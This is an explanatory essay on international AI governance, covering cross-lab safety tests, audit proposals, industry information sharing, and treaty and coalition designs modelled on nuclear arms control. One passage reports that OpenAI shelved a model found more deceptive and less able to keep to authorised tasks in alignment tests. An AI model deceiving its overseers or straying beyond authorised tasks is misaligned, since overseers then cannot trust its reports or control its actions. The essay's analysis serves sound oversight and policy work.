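In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models, an arrangement closer to one in which the parties to an agreement inspect each other. They published the results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They looked for misalignment and a tendency to invent facts, among other problems, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Each company relaxed some of the outer safeguards on its models to keep them from interfering with the tests.

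Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, was better aligned than Anthropic's own models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable in simulated attempts at misuse. Anthropic has a commercial reason to find fault with a competitor, so its praise for o3 is more convincing than the same praise from OpenAI would have been. Each company's models also underwent tests that its own staff had not designed.

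But all the models were already publicly available. The testers could not have found a dangerous model that a rival was using in secret, or a worrying result the rival had left out of its reports. Access also depended on goodwill, whereas a treaty inspector would want it guaranteed in the treaty. Wired's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* (2025) reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access in late July, accusing OpenAI of breaking the terms of service, but had promised to keep access open for safety tests.

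### Proposals for audit standards

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance so that readers can tell a quick review from a thorough one. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they check continuously and use methods meant to withstand deliberate deception. METR's October review, which relied on one document from the company, and its later work inside Anthropic's offices would clearly belong at different levels. A common scale would help a group of developers agree on how much inspection each should accept.

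In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that the science is not yet advanced enough to support the auditing people discuss (Cotra, 2026). She writes that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure the risk. For now, she wants evaluators to act more like scientists, producing evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Outsiders could then judge the evaluators too, and a company would gain less from hiring a lenient one.

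Each proposal suits a different kind of promise. An auditor could check today whether a company ran the tests listed in its framework. But whether a model is safe enough to release is still largely a scientific question, and a certificate would hide the disagreement about it. Redactions are an obstacle to Cotra's approach, because the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment was the kind she wants companies and outside scientists to see.

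### What rivals may tell one another

The main private channel between American developers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models or their safeguards, threats from people trying to misuse the models, and new capabilities of concern. For example, if one company discovers a prompt that makes its model explain how to grow a pathogen, it can warn the others so they can test the prompt on their own models.

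The warnings that the forum's members share are similar to the general information that Wassenaar's members share about suspicious buyers and routes. The forum does not publish the warnings or count them by company, so an outsider cannot do what GAO did and find out which members never send any. The agreement also lets members release a model after another member has reported a danger.

Competition law makes closer cooperation risky. American and European law forbid agreements between competitors that restrict competition, and courts can treat an exchange of sensitive commercial information as evidence of one. Warning a competitor about a prompt involving a pathogen is fairly safe because it doesn't disclose prices or plans. The US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information on cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns. If two companies told each other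 their release dates and then both delayed, customers could complain that they had agreed to hold back competing products. A safety reason might be a good defence, but lawyers would rather not have to rely on it. The US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, which removed one source of reassurance.

Cotra reports that private sharing between companies is legally and socially difficult, and that people who have tried to set up a programme for sharing evidence about risk this way found it very hard in practice. Researchers therefore learn about competitors' safety work mainly from published papers and reports, which often leave out the details needed to copy it.

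AI developers can issue public warnings more easily than they can accept outside scrutiny. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies signed an open letter saying that organisations had only months to prepare for cyberattacks that use AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The letter asked other organisations to strengthen their defences and did not require the signatories to reveal anything about their own models.

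### Telling a government first

On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government before the public. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

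Anthropic had handled an earlier discovery differently. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use, so attackers could do little with the details, whereas the December findings concerned algorithms that people were using.

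Governments had time to act first. On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to the new standards. The Record reported that the United States also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The public cannot examine the evidence, but because a government agency has confirmed the discovery, the claim does not rest only on the word of two companies about to benefit from the publicity.

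The case shows that rivals can coordinate a sensitive announcement, and that a government can pass a company's warning to an ally without publishing it. It was an easier case than most, because the weakness lay in other people's systems and neither company had to admit a fault or delay a product. The companies issued a joint statement, so they were in contact beforehand, but they have not said when they first told each other about the weakness, or whether one would have told the other if it had found the weakness alone.

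### A held-back model and no denial notice

Supplier governments tell one another when they refuse an export, so that the buyer can't just go to another seller. AI developers have no known equivalent. The nearest examples are companies' public statements about models they have restricted or decided not to release.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its framework. It planned to release the model broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The announcement had some of the content of a denial notification, because it named the product, the danger and the customers who would not get it. A no-undercut rule would also have required Anthropic or Google to consult OpenAI before offering the same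 abilities to everyone. No such requirement exists, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to impress investors before selling shares to the public.

Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI has since said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

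The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's standards can require it to give something up, but it is much less useful as a warning to competitors. Jain's public explanation gave a general reason, with much less detail than a Wassenaar refusal notice about a sensitive item. It left out the failed tests, scores and suspected cause, which rivals would need to look for the same fault in their own models. OpenAI may have shared more through the Frontier Model Forum, whose agreement could cover such a warning, but neither has said so.

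A notice would also have to serve a different purpose here. If Canada refuses to sell a machine tool to a missile factory, the same type of machine from Japan would be just as dangerous there. But a rival's model may not share GPT-6.1 Astra's deceptiveness, which could have come from something peculiar to Astra's training. Consulting before a rival releases its model would make sense for a shared danger, such as the ability to break into computer networks. For a fault in training, a prompt technical description would help more than a duty to consult, and would be less likely to look like an agreement to delay products.

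OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after the decision became public. Its rivals could test it like any other customer, but they could not compare it with the model OpenAI had held back.

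## Arguments over a small-group approach to AI

No group of states has yet agreed to limit AI and check compliance, so the debate over whether to try relies on precedents, mainly nuclear arms control. Supporters and critics often cite the same cases but disagree about how closely AI resembles them.

### Six proposals

The Uppsala event that produced the studies of inspection clauses also produced two proposals. Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments begin by overseeing individual laboratories while preparing for an international inspectorate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a treaty organisation with a worldwide monitoring network. It would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing, and an anomaly would trigger an inspection.

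Other writers favour coalitions. In a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on democracies to share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other, deny them to adversaries and coordinate their safety rules. He wants membership to be so valuable that other countries accept the coalition's standards to join. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) suggests that middle powers form small groups around their strengths in the AI supply chain, so that neither superpower can dictate terms to them. In a stricter version, middle powers would ban superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task, and restrict trade with any country that did not join the ban.

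*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, contains a draft agreement that the United States and China would lead. The group in charge would be very small, but its members would be rivals.

The newest and least detailed proposal comes from Britain. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four aims: people should be able to notice when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check developers; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

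| Proposal | Who makes the promise | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government oversight of laboratories | Laboratories, and later states | Their governments, and later an international inspectorate | Not specified |
| Global monitoring network | States that join the treaty | A new international organisation | An inspection, but no stated penalty |
| Coalition of middle powers | Member states | Not specified | In the stricter version, penalties rising from export controls to economic isolation |
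| Coalition of democracies | Member states, which regulate their own companies | Independent testers check models, but nobody checks members | Governments could block a dangerous model; no stated penalty for a member |
| Agreement led by the United States and China | Both countries, then as many others as possible | Both countries separately, and the coalition's inspectors | Diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then action to disrupt the project |
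| Manchester Compact | G20 governments, with developers asked to cooperate | Independent experts | No announced penalty |

### How well the precedents fit

Chennery and colleagues base their first step on the finding that parties to two-party treaties nearly always inspect each other. Those parties were states, and each could refuse inspections if the other did. A laboratory can't inspect its government, so the better precedent is an exporter overseen by its licensing ministry. That precedent is encouraging on enforcement, since Japanese police could search Toshiba Machine's offices. But other governments would still have to judge whether the overseeing government was doing its job, and Japan had repeatedly denied Toshiba Machine's sale before the search. If each government in a group oversaw its own laboratories, the group would need a common standard of oversight, as CoCom's members did.

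The monitoring network borrows from the system that detects nuclear tests, which has more than 300 stations. Distant sensors can often identify an explosion by the waves it sends out. Electricity records can show that a data centre is busy but reveal much less about what it is doing, so false alarms could be common. If the network monitored 1,000 data centres and wrongly flagged each one once every two years, inspectors would make 500 needless visits a year. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency makes about 3,000 checks a year at some 1,300 facilities.

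Automatic inspections would still have a political advantage. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states have tended not to demand challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful protector. If data triggered the inspection, no government would have to make an accusation. But the members would have to agree on the triggers beforehand, and a state that expected to set them off would argue for less sensitive ones.

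Amodei's coalition resembles CoCom, but CoCom's members could veto each other's sales, while members of his coalition would keep full authority over their own affairs. He describes no way to find out whether a member is letting chips through to an adversary. He also calls the MATCH Act a good first step, although the Dutch government sees the bill as an attempt to dictate its policy. A coalition that depends on voluntary coordination may struggle to start by threatening one of its most important suppliers.

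Middle powers have something to bargain with, such as ASML's lithography machines, but Liu also gives an example of how such an advantage can disappear. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers. In the stricter version, middle powers would also have to impose heavy costs on their largest trading partners and bear much of the loss themselves. Downs and colleagues' theory implies that a promise this demanding needs strong penalties to hold the members together, but a coalition would find it painful to punish a member whose help it needed against a superpower.

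Scher and colleagues propose the most detailed limits. Their agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the two leading countries would have to stop doing training runs of a size they had already completed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required much less of the countries that led it, because it let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons while other members gave up the option of acquiring them. The treaty is good evidence that rivals can cooperate to restrict third parties, but weaker evidence that they would restrict themselves this severely.

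The draft would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. At the chip speed assumed in the earlier examples, 16 chips would take 18 days to reach the lower threshold and nearly five years to reach the upper one. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years at that rate, the same 16 chips could take under seven months to train a model as capable as one trained at today's upper threshold. The draft therefore also restricts research on training methods, and relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to detect forbidden work, which Harack and colleagues thought too unreliable to depend on alone.

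Burnham has in mind the more recent precedent of Gordon Brown. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, describes how Brown used Britain's last G20 presidency to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. Brown's counterparts had just lived through that crisis, whereas G20 governments still disagree about how dangerous AI is. Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026) reported in September that Washington would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI.

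Britain may be able to work around that objection by using existing bodies. Burnham has offered other countries the help of the AI Security Institute, which is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. The Manchester summit will follow in November 2027, according to Barker's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026). The government is putting an international agreement ahead of a dedicated British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If it keeps to that order, the institute will continue to rely largely on developers giving it access voluntarily.

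### The debate over the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital, harder to detect, fast-changing and largely in private hands, and experts disagree more about its dangers.

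Hatz accepts these differences but thinks that nuclear history remains useful in three ways. It provides concepts for describing rivalry, shows which approaches are likely to fail, and shows that governments have seriously considered radical ideas. Between 1944 and 1951, for example, officials discussed giving an international organisation control of all dangerous nuclear work. These uses don't depend on AI being much like nuclear weapons, but they also don't show whether a particular nuclear inspection system would work for AI, which anyone designing an inspectorate needs to know.

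Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure by the strongest verification system in each of three fields: preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, limiting American and Russian arsenals, and banning nuclear tests. There were at most a few known attempts at serious cheating, and the systems detected them all. Earlier, weaker systems missed secret nuclear facilities, but the weapons programmes involved were discovered or abandoned before they produced a bomb.

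This is encouraging, although few governments seriously tested the strongest systems. Baker's more useful finding may be that every one of those systems followed a weaker one. International inspectors began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's civil nuclear facilities, and the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. He recommends that states likewise start with an incomplete system for AI that they can extend quickly when governments are willing. He also thinks they need to develop ways of checking chips without exposing secrets. With such preparations, he expects the foreseeable difficulties to be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors overcame.

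Baker considered only training that uses thousands of specialised chips, but models can now also improve by doing more computing while they answer. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) still defends monitoring large training runs as a source of warning rather than a measure of what a model can do.

### Copied software and visible data centres

AI differs most from nuclear material after training. If someone takes 75 kg of uranium from a plant, the plant is 75 kg short at its next stocktaking. But a model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, can be copied onto a one-terabyte drive while the original stays in place. No material balance would reveal the theft, and destroying the original would not remove the copy.

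Training is much easier to observe, because a large run needs thousands of chips in buildings with heavy power and cooling. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks whether governments could keep data centres visible by agreeing not to put them in bunkers or submarines, and whether tracking chips early would make a secret centre less likely. These measures would be easier to agree on before anyone had a hidden centre to protect. But inspectors would have to act during the run. Daley points out that if they discover a forbidden run only after the model has been trained and copied, they can report it but are too late to warn anyone.

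Fujimoto and Benz (2026) raise a more basic difficulty in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that outside experts can repeat. For example, American inspectors could measure neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No comparable instrument can show that a model will behave dangerously, and techniques for examining a model's internal workings are not yet reliable enough to settle an argument between experts.

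This objection has little force against a limit on computing, because inspectors can physically measure chips, electricity and network traffic, but it is a serious problem for a promise never to release a model that could help make a biological weapon. A group could instead promise only to run specified tests, which auditors can already check. Fujimoto and Benz also suggest that it may be too early for limits on military AI, and that leading countries could begin with measures for openness and cooperation.

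### A closed group or a universal body

Amodei's coalition would start with countries that already agree on much. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that its inspectors could inspect only where trust already existed, while the danger might be elsewhere. Countries outside the coalition might also later have to follow rules they had no part in writing. Many developing countries have weak health systems and cyber defences, so they could suffer badly from a failure in a laboratory they had never been allowed to inspect.

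In 2025, Scher and colleagues roughly estimated that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They thought a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up, unless the two countries enforced it worldwide. Based on these estimates, which are uncertain and more than a year old, adding China would probably gain far more time than adding another friendly country with no leading developer. For a limit on the most capable models, Ryan's objection therefore applies most strongly to leaving out China.

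A universal body also has weaknesses. Ryan himself recalls that negotiators spent years on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. He concludes that the design of checks for AI should start early, and wants the UN General Assembly to begin the work. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a nearly worldwide treaty can have inspectors; it has about 100. But it bans weapons that few governments openly defend, while many governments want the most capable AI for themselves.

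Nuclear export controls combined the two approaches. The Nuclear Suppliers Group was closed, but it made supply conditional on inspections by an agency open to any country. Its members could coordinate quickly, and buyers did not have to accept American or Soviet inspectors. A small group of AI chip suppliers could likewise make sales conditional on independent inspection, but they would first need an inspectorate that buyers trusted, and none exists for AI.

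The group's motives would also matter to outsiders. Hatz describes research that contrasts the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international authority would have controlled nuclear technology. The Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance and rejected it. The later treaty became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. A group that openly aims to keep its members ahead in AI gives rivals the same reason to refuse inspection.

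Recent events suggest that countries may have to choose between American and Chinese AI groups. In August 2026, China Economic Review's *US to tell partners to pick side in AI race* (2026) cited a leaked memo, obtained by Reuters, about a letter to 35 countries. The letter would warn them that they could not belong to the American coalition if they joined China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Kazakhstan, which has important minerals, had joined both. After ten Pax Silica participants signed a new declaration that autumn, the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily objected in *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026). If countries have to choose, they will be less willing to admit inspectors from the other side, and companies with offices on both sides will find it harder to follow one set of safety rules.

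### Whether inspectors would learn too much

In early 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, but their science did not determine either number. Each government was weighing doubt about compliance against the risk of spying. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

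Daley fears that AI could turn this old problem into a cycle. A country worried about spies limits what inspectors may see. The other country then has more doubts, and opponents of the agreement at home demand stricter checks, which revive the fear of spies. AI-assisted analysis makes the cycle worse. If a laboratory's reported training fell from 30 million chip-hours a month to 5 million, a rival could guess that a large run had finished and that a new model was coming.

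Reporting less often would hide the timing but slow the checks. The 87-day training run in the earlier example could begin and end between two quarterly reports. Daley instead suggests reporting to a joint technical office, with companies keeping tamper-evident records under national law. The office would request managed access if the records didn't match the known number of chips, and each host could check what information inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. He concedes that it is still conjecture whether this would work against a determined state.

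He also recommends joint trials before governments commit to a treaty. Scientists from several countries spent two decades developing methods that later went into the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. AI changes too quickly to wait that long, so he proposes short trials whose results engineers can revise. Laboratories, cloud providers and chipmakers could start them without waiting for diplomats.

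### Whether limits would favour cheaters

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose any agreement with China. They argue that American courts would enforce an agreement at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese laboratories ignored it. They add that China would gain by slowing down the leader because it is behind. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and what they call an extremely poor Soviet record of compliance.

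Dodge and Hochberg's reading of that record conflicts with Baker's. He writes that most observers think the superpowers mostly kept to their treaties limiting nuclear arms. The disagreement is partly about what to count. The Krasnoyarsk radar was a clear breach, but the Soviet Union did not secretly double its missile force. Versailles supports a narrower point than the one they make, because other governments knew about the German violations and failed to act. Better inspectors would not have helped, and abandoning the limits would not have made those governments more willing to enforce them.

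Their argument about detection is stronger. If cheating on AI limits is nearly impossible to notice, the honest side loses by agreeing to them. They think inspection cannot work because the same model can write a legal brief and help with an online fraud. That is a good reason not to base an agreement on how people use models, but it has much less bearing on whether inspectors could find a training run that occupied 20,000 chips for three months.

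Dodge and Hochberg propose instead that the United States deny chips, software and expertise to China and other adversaries, and press allies to follow. But they also describe how poorly the present controls work. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over allegedly diverted servers containing restricted chips, and a Reuters review found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking to use such chips through cloud services. Denial avoids having to trust China's promises, but it still depends on many buyers keeping theirs. It therefore needs its own end-use checks, often in countries that have not agreed to them.

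A limited bargain would reduce the reward for cheating. Daley imagines the United States and China declaring large training runs in advance, without capping their size. An honest country would lose some secrecy but could continue its research. Even this bargain would appeal to the two countries only if neither expected a short lead to become permanent, since a country that did would have a strong reason to hide its progress.

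### How companies differ from states

Developers are easier to investigate than states in one important respect, because a government can require records by law, send inspectors and ask a court to punish a refusal. The Nuclear Suppliers Group could do none of this to Russia when Russia shipped fuel to Tarapur. Developers also depend on cloud providers, chip suppliers, banks and investors, which keep records that the developers don't control.

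A fine that deters ordinary carelessness may be too small to deter a company that expects to win a new market. Suppose a company with an annual turnover of €50 billion faces the maximum fine of 3 per cent under the EU's AI Act, or €1.5 billion, and would also lose any gain from the breach if caught. If breaking a rule would earn it €500 million, a detection rate above 25 per cent would make the breach unprofitable on average. If releasing a model early would earn it €3 billion, the rate would have to exceed 67 per cent.

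But a government's authority stops at its borders, so a norm that covers both American and Chinese developers would still need the two governments to trust or inspect each other. A government can also order a company to refuse inspectors, especially if the work is for its armed forces. It may be reluctant to punish a company it regards as a national asset, much as CoCom's members were sometimes slow to investigate their own exporters.

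Direct competition makes inspection harder. Argentina and Brazil did not compete for customers with the centrifuges their inspectors saw, whereas AI developers sell similar products to the same buyers and hire from the same pool of engineers. An inspector who learned how one company had halved its training costs would know something very valuable to all the others. Even an honest report on how close the rivals were could do harm. Hatz cites research suggesting that races are particularly dangerous when competitors are closely matched, so evidence that a rival had nearly caught up might persuade the leader to cut its testing short.

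Competition also makes inspectors harder to find. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate could borrow staff from the companies, as ABACC does from the nuclear industry, but those staff would be inspecting their employer's competitors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also expect AI to change substantially every 6 to 24 months, so the inspectorate would often have to retrain people and revise its procedures.

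States rarely disappear or change location, while companies can merge, sell a model or move a training run to a rented data centre abroad. When the Soviet Union broke up, Russia took over its place in the main nuclear treaties, but the buyer of an AI company may have no duty to keep the seller's voluntary promises. A norm could reduce this problem by requiring members to pass on their obligations whenever they sell or license a model, and by covering the computing they rent as well as what they own.
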